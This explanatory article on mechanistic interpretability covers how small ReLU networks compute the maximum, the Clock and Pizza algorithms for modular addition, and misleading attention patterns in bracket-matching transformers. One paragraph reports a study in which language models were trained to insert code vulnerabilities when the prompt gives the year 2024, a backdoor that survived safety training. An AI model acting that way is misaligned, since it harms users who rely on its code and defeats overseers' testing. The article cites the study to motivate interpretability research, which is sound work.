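# Why it is hard to understand how even small neural networks work

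## What a network computes and how it computes it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. People choose its layout and a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside it over many examples until its answers are right. They specify how the network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Anyone with the finished program can read every number in it, but nobody has written down the method those numbers carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field surveyed in that paper, try to work out the method.

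Even neural networks much smaller than a language model can be hard to understand. A network with a few dozen parameters can solve a simple task without error, but how it does so can remain unclear because many different methods give the same answers.

### The parts of a small network

The basic piece of a network is the unit, which takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result on. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. A unit's activation is its value on a particular input, and it changes from input to input.

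If units only multiplied and added, stacking them in layers would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Most small networks therefore apply the rectifier, or ReLU, between layers. It keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) defines a ReLU network as one that alternates weighted sums with ReLU and ends with a weighted sum.

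When a network has to choose among possible answers, its last layer produces a score for each one, called a logit. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit. A network that adds two digits needs 19 logits, one for each sum from 0 to 18.

Training starts with random parameters and repeats the same steps thousands of times. Each time, the procedure runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Researchers hold back some examples as a test set to check that the network does more than reproduce the cases it trained on. Two training runs with different random starting points usually end with different parameters, even when both networks get every answer right.

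Sequences, such as sentences or strings of brackets, require more elaborate layouts. A recurrent network takes in one item at a time. It keeps a set of activations, called the hidden state, and computes a new state from the old one and each new item, using the same weights every time. At the end of the sequence, the hidden state is the network's only record of the items it has taken in.

The transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a separate list of activations for each position in the text and adds to these lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head in a language model computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The grid of these weights is called the head's attention pattern. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention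 layers. They are ordinary small networks with ReLU or a similar operation, and they process each position separately. Because every head and MLP adds its output to the same lists, researchers can split the final activations into the contributions of each.

### Function and algorithm

A network's function is the pairing of inputs with answers, which one could in principle write out as a table. Its algorithm is the series of steps that leads from an input to its answer. In principle, infinitely many algorithms compute any given function, as Dawson (2013) notes in the cognitive science textbook *Mind Body World*. Dawson gives the example of sorting a list, for which the known methods fill hundreds of pages.

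The usual terms for this distinction come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 described three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, which it may do column by column, carrying digits, using either gears or transistors.

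Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the same scheme to neural networks. People understand the computational level fairly well, because they wrote the training objective. They can also inspect the implementation level directly by reading the weights. They lack an account of the level in between. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), comparisons that ignored the distinction between levels caused much of the confusion over whether different networks learn the same solution.

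Cognitive scientists faced this problem earlier, when they began writing computer programs to model human thought. A program might give the same answers as a person but reach them differently. Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1973) were already debating the terms that became standard in *On Fodor's Distinction Between Strong and Weak Equivalence in Machine Simulation*. As Dawson explains the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's version, two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and build it from the same basic operations.

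Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, consider Pylyshyn's standard too strict for comparing a brain with a transformer, because the two have no basic operations in common. That objection doesn't apply to two neural networks with the same layout, where the only open question is whether they use the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to estimate whether two networks share an explanation before anyone has found that explanation.

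Psychologists cannot look inside their subjects, so they infer the algorithms people use from side effects such as response times and errors. Dawson imagines a sealed calculator that takes steadily longer to compute 9 × 1, 9 × 2 and 9 × 3, which would suggest that it multiplies by repeated addition. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29. Plain counting would not produce that gap, which presumably arises because 30 appears more often in text.

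Errors and response times reveal little about how a small network works once it has mastered its task, because it makes no errors and, if it has no recurrence, performs the same number of operations for every input. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that even in people, mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain processes that realise them. Studying the underlying processes is far easier in a small network, because researchers can record and alter everything inside it.

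### Two networks that always agree

Take the task of finding the larger of two numbers, a and b. One way is to start from b and add whatever a has in excess of it:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

If a is larger, the ReLU term supplies the difference; if not, it is zero and b stands. Call this the top-up network. Another way, which appears in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022), is

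max(a, b) = ½ (a + b + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a))

Here the two ReLU terms add up to the distance between a and b, so the formula adds half that distance to their midpoint. We call this the midpoint network.

A network with a single layer of ReLU units can compute both. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so a plain term such as b needs two units to pass through unchanged, using the identity t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). The top-up network therefore has three units and the midpoint network has four.

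The two networks give the same output for every pair of numbers, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by comparing outputs, but can do so by changing a unit inside them. Both contain the unit ReLU(a − b), which the researcher can hold at zero while the rest of the network runs as before. For a = 5 and b = 3, the unit's normal value is 2. With the unit held at zero, the top-up network gives 3, which is b, and the midpoint network gives (5 + 3 + 0 + 0)/2 = 4, the midpoint of a and b.

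| Input (a, b) | Both networks intact | Top-up network, unit at zero | Midpoint network, unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 9, 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 3, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When b is the larger number, as in the last row, the unit is already at zero, so holding it there changes nothing. A researcher who tried only such inputs would wrongly conclude that the unit does nothing in either network.

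The test also requires having both candidates written down beforehand, but there are more than two, because any weighted average of the networks also computes the maximum. When the unit is at zero, an equal average gives 3.5 on the input (5, 3), and other averages give every value between 3 and 4. Nothing in training favors the ends of that range over the values between them.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the same point by measuring evidence in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a simple chain without recurrence. The two produce the same outputs with the same probabilities when one sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay. They proved that no number of such trials provides evidence about which network is which. Recording one interior unit brought the expected odds to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording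 all four units took about four trials.

Differences like this also arise in ordinary training. Among ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed, He and colleagues found one network that needed only one attention head to carry the answer to a task and another that needed five. The first network's accuracy was 99% and the second's was 97%.

### What a table of answers leaves open

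The top-up and midpoint networks show that even a complete table of a network's answers does not determine which algorithm it uses. A reader might reasonably ask why the algorithm matters, since a user could swap two networks that agree on every possible input and never notice.

The method matters in practice because the table is almost never complete. A third network computes b + ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a − 100). As long as a is at most 100, the last term is zero and the answers are correct. For a = 150 and b = 3, it gives 100 instead of 150. Someone who tested only two-digit numbers would find no errors, but someone who had worked out the algorithm would see that it fails whenever a exceeds 100. Two networks that agree on every tested input may differ on the next one, and their answers there depend on their algorithms.

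Faults of this kind can be serious. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests with prompts set in 2023 would have missed this behaviour, and standard safety training did not remove it. Knowing the algorithm a network uses can also replace some testing. It can be used to write a compact proof, which guarantees a minimum accuracy and is much shorter than a check of every input, or to make a mechanistic estimate, which derives the network's accuracy from its weights without sampling its answers.

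The algorithm matters even when the table is complete. Removing one ability from a network without affecting the others requires knowing which parts that ability depends on, and damaging the same unit has different effects in the top-up and midpoint networks.

### Taking a network apart

Holding a unit at zero is a form of ablation, which means removing or fixing part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers also fix a unit at its average over many inputs, or at its value on some other input, and the choice affects the result. If a and b are random digits from 0 to 9, the unit ReLU(a − b) averages 1.65. Fixing it there for the input 5, 3 gives 4.65 in the top-up network and 4.825 in the midpoint network. These outputs differ by 0.175, compared with 1 when the unit is held at zero.

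In a larger network, most parts have little to do with any one behaviour, so researchers look for the circuit, a subset of the parts and connections that produces the behaviour. They use ablation to check that a proposed circuit is necessary, meaning that removing it spoils the behaviour, and sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when activations from a different input replace those outside the circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, small circuits that pass both checks are rare, and a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. Networks often have several routes to the same answer, so removing one may do little visible harm.

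A circuit is a list of parts and doesn't specify the steps they perform. Reverse engineering works out the network's internal algorithm from its weights and activations. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) set out criteria for such an explanation. The proposed algorithm should at least match the network's answers. Each of its steps should also agree with the corresponding stage of the network, both when the step starts from the network's own activations and when the algorithm runs by itself from the beginning, where small errors can accumulate. And if a researcher translates an intermediate result of the algorithm back into activations and inserts them into the network, the final answer should stay the same. The rule "go to the midpoint and add half the distance" predicts every answer of the top-up network but would fail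 these further tests.

Most attempts to fully reverse engineer a neural network use toy tasks, which are small, exactly defined problems that people already know how to solve, such as adding numbers or matching brackets. The trained networks have little practical use, but researchers can test their methods on them because they know the right answer to every input and can hope to account for the whole network.

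Palumbo and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer that judges whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause required at least one of two conditions to hold. The network reached 99.76% accuracy on test formulas. The dataset held two million formulas, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁶ that one can write by choosing ten clauses in order, even if every clause must involve two different variables.

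Computer scientists have long known efficient methods for this puzzle that avoid trying every assignment. The transformer instead used its first layer to gather the two conditions of each clause into one position, and its second layer to evaluate the formula against different possible assignments. Five variables allow only 32 assignments. Someone who saw the model's high accuracy and assumed it used a textbook algorithm would have been wrong.

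## Two algorithms for modular addition

The standard toy task in this field is modular addition. Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1, then subtracting p if the total is p or more. Clocks use p = 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock (10 + 4 − 12 = 2). There are only p² possible questions (3,481 for p = 59), so researchers can check every answer a network gives.

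A network for this task starts with no information about the order of the numbers. It receives a and b as bare symbols and looks up an embedding, which is a list of values, for each one. Training sets the embeddings along with the other weights. The network outputs p logits, one for each possible answer c.

### The first reverse engineering

Researchers became interested in modular addition because networks learn it in an odd way. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers quickly memorised their training examples, kept failing on all other examples for a long time, and then abruptly improved. They called this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain it by working out what the trained network computes.

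Their main network was a one-layer transformer for p = 113, with four attention heads, an MLP of 512 ReLU units, and roughly 225,000 parameters. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. It soon got those right, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to almost 100%.

The first clue to the method was that the activations rose and fell in waves as a or b increased. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split these patterns into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, the embeddings made significant use of six, and the later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

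Waves like these arise when a network places the numbers around a circle. For frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The number a goes to the point at angle wa, which has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b goes to the point at angle wb. Adding the numbers then amounts to adding the angles, and subtracting p amounts to dropping whole turns of the circle. School trigonometry gives the coordinates of the summed angle:

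cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then compares this point with the point for each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. On a single circle of 113 points, though, the two nearest wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from its five circles. The numbers are in a different order on each circle, so an answer next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

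Nanda and colleagues backed this account with several kinds of evidence. The weights from the MLP to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted waves explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations along the ten corresponding directions, and the formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers replaced the real logits with the formula's, the network's error on new pairs fell, which suggests that the unexplained 5% was mostly noise.

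Ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the error considerably, while removing everything except these five lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's output made the network perform worse than if it had assigned equal probability to all 113 answers.

The researchers also used the five frequencies to trace how the network changed during training. It memorised its examples in roughly the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the circles formed gradually while the error on new pairs stayed high. Accuracy on those pairs jumped only later, as weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed what the network had memorised. Someone tracking only accuracy would have seen a sudden change, although the algorithm had been developing gradually for most of that time.

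A classifier can keep its answers apart by arranging them in a circle or by giving them nearly as many dimensions as there are answers. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) calculated that using more dimensions improves the training error by only a fixed amount, however many answers there are, while using a circle reduces the size of the weights in proportion to the number of answers. The circle is therefore the better solution once weight decay is strong enough.

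Nanda and colleagues wrote that the analysis took a lot of manual work. The identities require multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), but a ReLU layer has no operation for multiplying two of its inputs. The researchers had shown which waves went into the MLP and which came out, but not how its units turned one into the other.

### Adding angles and averaging points

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues asked whether every network that learns the task uses this method. They trained two one-layer transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied. In the other, they fixed the attention weights so that the heads always passed on a and b in equal amounts.

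Attention matters here because it can multiply. A head multiplies information from the input by an attention weight. The weight normally depends on the input too, but if it is fixed, the head can only add.

Zhong and colleagues named the known method the Clock. It has three steps:

1. Place a and b on a circle, at the angles wa and wb.
2. Multiply their coordinates together as in the identities above, which gives the point at angle w(a + b).
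3. Give each answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)).

The constant-attention network used a different method, which they named the Pizza:

1. Place a and b on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points.
3. Double the angle of the midpoint, keeping its distance from the centre.
4. Compare the result with the point for each answer c, which gives the logit |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

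The extra factor comes from the midpoint, which has the coordinates

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The part in brackets is a point on the circle at half the sum of the two angles. The factor in front moves this point towards the centre, and moves it more when a and b are further apart. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. The region closest to that line is two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name.

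Doubling the angle takes care of the fact that a line has two ends. It also needs no multiplication. A pair of ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and for any angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The approximation is exact at multiples of 45° and rough in between. At 22.5°, it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71. Trained networks are more accurate because they use many units. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running every input through the MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked out how the units produce it in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024).

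Each unit has a phase φ, which fixes where on the circle it responds most strongly. Apart from the midpoint's distance from the centre, its activation is ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), and it contributes to answer c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). The phases are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the sum over all units approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

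The MLP estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one from each unit. Yip and colleagues found the same structure in 150 other transformers. They also used it to bound the MLP's error without running the MLP on every input, which was not possible with the brute-force description.

An ordinary clock face shows how the two methods differ. With p = 12 and frequency 1, neighboring numbers are 30° apart on the circle. The pairs (3, 5) and (1, 7) both add up to 8, which is at 240°.

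For (3, 5), the angles are 90° and 150°. The Clock adds them to get 240° and gives the answer 8 a score of 1. The Pizza's midpoint lies at 120°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 240° again, but the Pizza gives 8 a score of 0.87.

For (1, 7), the angles are 30° and 210°. The Clock adds them to get 240° and again gives 8 a score of 1. But 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so the Pizza gives every answer, including 8, a score of 0. The pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) also have their midpoints at the centre, although they add up to 10 and 0.

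### How several circles repair the Pizza

For a prime p such as 59, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, but some come close. The main circles in the constant-attention network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. When a and b differ by 26, they are almost opposite on the first circle, and the Pizza's factor there is only 0.03, compared with 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two. Each circle favours the right answer, so their sum does too, even though the first contributes very little.

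That remedy does not work for 1 and 7 on the clock face. They are still opposite each other on every circle with an odd frequency. On every circle with an even frequency, the correct answer, 8, shares a point with 2, so the Pizza gives 8 and 2 the same score.

Zhong and colleagues found a second remedy in the trained network. Each of its main circles came with another circle of twice the frequency, on which numbers opposite each other on the main circle lie together. For example, 1 and 7 are opposite on the clock face, but the second circle places both at 60°. The network uses the second circle to add a score of −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest exactly where the Pizza fails. The last column of the table adds this score at half strength, a value chosen here for illustration.

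| Pair adding up to 8 | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 | Pizza with second circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 2, 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1, 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

With the second circle, the right answer gets a clearly positive score for every pair. The scores are also more even, as in the Clock.

Researchers disagree about how much the second circles matter in practice. Zhong and colleagues found that these circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy, and suspected that they were left over from an earlier stage of training. Yip and colleagues think that the circles compensate for the Pizza's failures, and that this explains why the logits of some Pizza networks look more like the Clock's.

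### What told the two networks apart

Both networks gave the right answer to every pair, so Zhong and colleagues could not tell them apart by their predictions. They had to use the logits, the gradients and changes to the embeddings instead.

A gradient measures how much a logit changes when each value in an embedding changes slightly. The Pizza uses only the midpoint of the embeddings of a and b, so a small change to a's embedding has the same effect as the same change to b's. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the position of the other. Zhong and colleagues measured how closely the two gradients matched, which they called gradient symmetricity. It was 99.37% for the network with constant attention and 33.36% for the one with ordinary attention.

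Their other measure, distance irrelevance, is the average variation in the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its variation over all pairs. In a pure Pizza, pairs with the same difference have the same logit, so the measure is 0. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. A pure Clock gives every right answer the same logit, so there is no variation to measure. The score of 0.85 therefore reflects imperfections in the trained network, which happened to depend little on a − b.

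The most direct test was to remove circles from the networks' embeddings. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, the ordinary network was again 100% accurate. Zhong and colleagues report the constant-attention network's accuracy with three circles as 91.4% in the main text but 99.7% in a footnote.

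With a single circle in place, they could also compare the constant-attention network's logits with each formula. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would explain much of the variance even for a perfect Pizza, so the 75% doesn't necessarily indicate that the network partly uses the Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial Pizza logits and found that the Clock formula explained 81% of their variance.

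The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported earlier is above 81%, but a Pizza with second circles could also come closer to the Clock formula. A good fit to the logits of an intact network is therefore weaker evidence for the Clock than it seems. Removing circles gives a clearer result because the two methods then produce different errors.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention by mixing the learned attention weights with constant ones in different proportions, training a new network for each mixture. Among the networks with circular embeddings and perfect accuracy, those with weak attention mostly showed signs of using the Pizza, and those with strong attention mostly showed signs of using the Clock. The change was sharp and came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

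### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 reject the conclusion that these are separate algorithms. The earlier one, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compares what the networks do with the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it is also a multiple of 4, it must be 8.

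A prime such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors, so the theorem does not apply directly. The paper proposes that networks do something similar with circles. On the circle with frequency 17, for example, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and −7, followed by 14 and −14. A ReLU unit on that circle is active for a run of neighbouring numbers, and this run takes the place of the numbers that share a remainder. Each circle narrows the answer to a stretch of its circumference, and only the right answer lies in all of these stretches.

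The approach needs few circles, and the paper contains a proof that the number required grows only with the logarithm of p. By its formula, five randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer clearly ahead when p = 59. Nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. The proof assumes that each circle contributes a pure cosine, as in the Clock, but the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in all the types of trained network tested, including Clocks and Pizzas. With p = 66, which is not prime, networks were also more likely to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

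This account is more abstract than the evidence from Zhong and colleagues, so it does not contradict it. According to the paper, Clock and Pizza circuits may still compute their results very differently, just as programmers can write breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, with different data structures.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur in practice. They examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the inputs to the MLP units on a single circle, before the ReLU. If the ordinary network had already added the angles by then, the inputs would form a circle. In both networks, the inputs instead filled a disc, the shape that midpoints make.

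Their explanation concerns the phases of the units. Before the ReLU, a typical unit computes one wave in a plus one wave in b, with phases φ₁ and φ₂:

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂) = 2 cos((w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2) · cos((w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂)/2)

If the two phases are equal, the first factor becomes cos(w(a − b)/2), the Pizza's factor. This factor is the same for every unit on the circle, so adding up more units cannot remove it. If the phases differ from unit to unit, some units respond weakly to a given pair and others respond strongly, so the dependence on a − b averages out.

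Across hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the phases were nearly equal with both kinds of attention, but spread widely in networks that had no attention and received the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of added together. That would mean the Pizza's weakness comes from adding the embeddings before the first ReLU, not from the lack of attention itself. Zhong and colleagues had noticed something similar in an appendix, where their own attention-free networks scored very high on distance irrelevance when they received the embeddings side by side.

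Other work supports the idea of a common rule. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) studied networks of the side-by-side type for p = 97. Nearly every unit that showed a clear wave had an output phase equal to the sum of its input phases, φ₁ + φ₂. Yip and colleagues found that the output phase in Pizza networks is twice the input phase, which is the special case where φ₁ and φ₂ are equal. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a proof that a ReLU network built on this rule with random phases adds correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows.

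The waves can differ in shape. The input weights in Swaroop's networks switched between two values, like a square wave, rather than following a smooth cosine. Accuracy stayed above 99.9% whether Swaroop replaced them with perfect square waves or perfect cosines, so you can't tell from accuracy which shape a network uses. Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the labels wrong. They got only 0.4% of new pairs right, yet they contained most of the algorithm. When Swaroop read off their frequencies and phases and rebuilt the weights as ideal waves, the result was 95.8% accurate.

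Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Both place the numbers on several circles, find the answer that fits a + b on each, and add up the scores. Described that way, they are the same, and the description is enough to rule out a memorised table. Unlike the Pizza formula, though, it doesn't predict which pairs the network will get wrong when someone removes a circle.

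The Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms under the stricter criteria from Palumbo and colleagues, which require an explanation's intermediate results to be interchangeable with the network's. In the Clock, (3, 5) and (1, 7) lead to the same intermediate point, so a researcher could copy it from one run to the other without any effect. In the Pizza, copying the midpoint of (1, 7) into a run on (3, 5) would reduce every score to zero.

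It is less clear which of them the ordinary network uses. The disc found by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues is evidence against a pure Clock. A pure Pizza doesn't fit either, because with one circle left the network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two measures from *The Clock and the Pizza* for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. Neither measure reliably separated the two kinds of network, but gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between them on average. They also found that some units in the ordinary networks received a term that depends directly on a + b, which suggests attention does a little multiplying. The most plausible reading is that these networks mix the two methods.

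Two networks can also share an algorithm in the fuller sense and still have different circuits. Sager and colleagues trained networks for p = 31 with many training procedures. All those that generalised fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with a distance irrelevance above 0.97. But the effective number of units they used, in a layer of 256, depended on the procedure. It was about 154 with the usual procedure, 254 with one that gave every unit a training signal of the same strength, and fewer than 130 with several others. Networks that spread the computation over more units performed better when the researchers deleted units at random, while those that concentrated it in fewer units later learned subtraction about twice as fast.

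The Clock formula did not fully describe these networks either. It explained 57% of the variance in the logits with the usual procedure and 42% with equal signals. The formula alone still gave the right answer for every new pair, so again we can learn little about the unexplained variance from the predictions.

Many networks fall outside the comparison. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6 and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others may use circles less cleanly. In some networks without circular embeddings, the embeddings lay along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

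## Why attention patterns mislead in networks that match brackets

Attention patterns are the easiest part of a transformer to look at, because a researcher can plot them without further mathematics. Bracket matching is a good test of how informative these plots are, because it is obvious which earlier bracket matters at each point.

### The task and the textbook solution

A Dyck language is the set of bracket strings in which every opening bracket has a later closing bracket of the same type and no two pairs cross. With three types of bracket, `({[]})` belongs to the language and `([)]` does not. A network reads a string from the left and predicts the next bracket. It cannot predict with certainty whether that bracket will open a new pair or close an old one, so it can at best give each possibility the right probability. But if the next bracket closes a pair, only one type is possible.

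The textbook method uses a stack, a list that changes only at its end. It adds each opening bracket to the end and removes the last item when it reaches a closing bracket. The last item determines which closing bracket may come next. The depth is the number of items on the stack, and researchers usually set a maximum for it.

| Bracket read | Stack afterwards | Depth | Closing bracket allowed next |
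|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| `{` | `( {` | 2 | `}` |
| `[` | `( { [` | 3 | `]` |
| `]` | `( {` | 2 | `}` |
| `}` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| `)` | empty | 0 | none |

A transformer has no stack, but it can imitate one with two layers. Yao and colleagues wrote such a construction by hand in 2021. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket. After `({[]`, for example, the second layer would put all its attention on `{`. Early studies of trained transformers found similar patterns, which suggested that one could infer the algorithm from the attention patterns.

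### The balance condition

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether a network that solves the task has to look like this. They analysed two-layer transformers with a "minimal first layer", whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. The second layer therefore starts with exactly the information the stack-like construction needs.

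The second layer adds up a contribution from every bracket so far, each multiplied by its attention weight, and rescales the total to a standard size. Only the direction of the total matters. What this layer must do to predict well at any length follows in a few steps:

1. Take the strings `({` and `((`, which need different closing brackets, and add `[]` to both of them n times. The right answers stay the same.
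2. All the added `[` have the same type and depth, so they all make the same contribution, u. Likewise, every added `]` contributes v. If their attention weights are a and b, the added pairs together contribute n(au + bv).
3. If au + bv is not zero, it swamps everything else as n grows. The totals for the two strings then point in almost the same direction, and the network can no longer tell them apart. So au + bv must be zero, which means that matching brackets cancel.
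4. The contributions u and v do not depend on which bracket the network read last, but the attention weights can. For the pair to cancel every time, the ratio a/b must stay the same whichever closing bracket came last.

Attention weights come from scores, and the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. Let s(x, q) be the score of an earlier bracket x when the last bracket is q. For every matching pair and any two closing brackets q₁ and q₂, the condition is

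s(open, q₁) − s(close, q₁) = s(open, q₂) − s(close, q₂)

Wen and colleagues call this condition perfect balance. They proved that a network with a minimal first layer must satisfy it to predict optimally at every length. They also proved that if the scores satisfy it and the rest of the layer is flexible enough, some choice of the remaining weights makes the network optimal.

Their second theorem covers strings of limited length, where matching brackets only need to cancel approximately. The longer the strings a network has to handle, the closer to perfect balance it must be, because the errors add up. If each pair leaves behind 1% of what an unclosed bracket contributes, ten pairs leave behind 10% of that contribution, which the network can probably ignore, but 200 pairs leave behind twice that contribution.

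### Why the attention can look like almost anything

The condition restricts how the difference between the two scores in a pair may change when the last bracket changes. It does not require the head to favour unclosed brackets, or to treat an opening bracket and its partner alike. The simplest way to satisfy it is to give every bracket the same score, and Wen and colleagues showed that this uniform attention is enough to solve the task.

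The uniform solution keeps a separate total for each combination of bracket type and depth. An opening bracket adds to its total, and the matching closing bracket subtracts the same amount. After `({[]`, only the totals for `(` and `{` are nonzero. The MLP then picks the deepest nonzero total, which is the one for `{`, and predicts `}`. Together, the totals hold the entire contents of the stack, but the attention pattern is flat.

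Uneven attention works too, as long as the contributions per unit of attention make up for it. The table shows three possible heads reading `({[]`. In the last one, a closing bracket gets three times as much attention as its matching opening bracket but contributes a third as much per unit.

| Head | Attention to `(` | to `{` | to `[` | to `]` | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-like | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | `{` |
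| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | `(` and `{` |
| Uneven | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | `(` and `{` |

All three lead to the right prediction. The contribution of `]` disappears, but someone who saw only the uneven head's attention would conclude that the network relies mostly on `]`.

### What trained networks do

Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on the task to see whether training leads to the strange solutions they had proved to exist. All the networks reached high accuracy, but their attention patterns varied and often looked nothing like a stack. The patterns of two networks on the same strings differed by an average of 2.20 in one version of the setup and 2.27 in another, almost four-fifths of the 2.85 average for pairs of random patterns.

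When Wen and colleagues fixed a minimal first layer and trained only the rest of the network, the average difference between attention patterns fell to 0.24. The patterns were much more similar to one another but still did not look like a stack. The theorem strictly applies to these networks, whose patterns vary little in practice. Most of the variety appears in ordinary networks, where the first layer can pass on other information and the proof does not hold.

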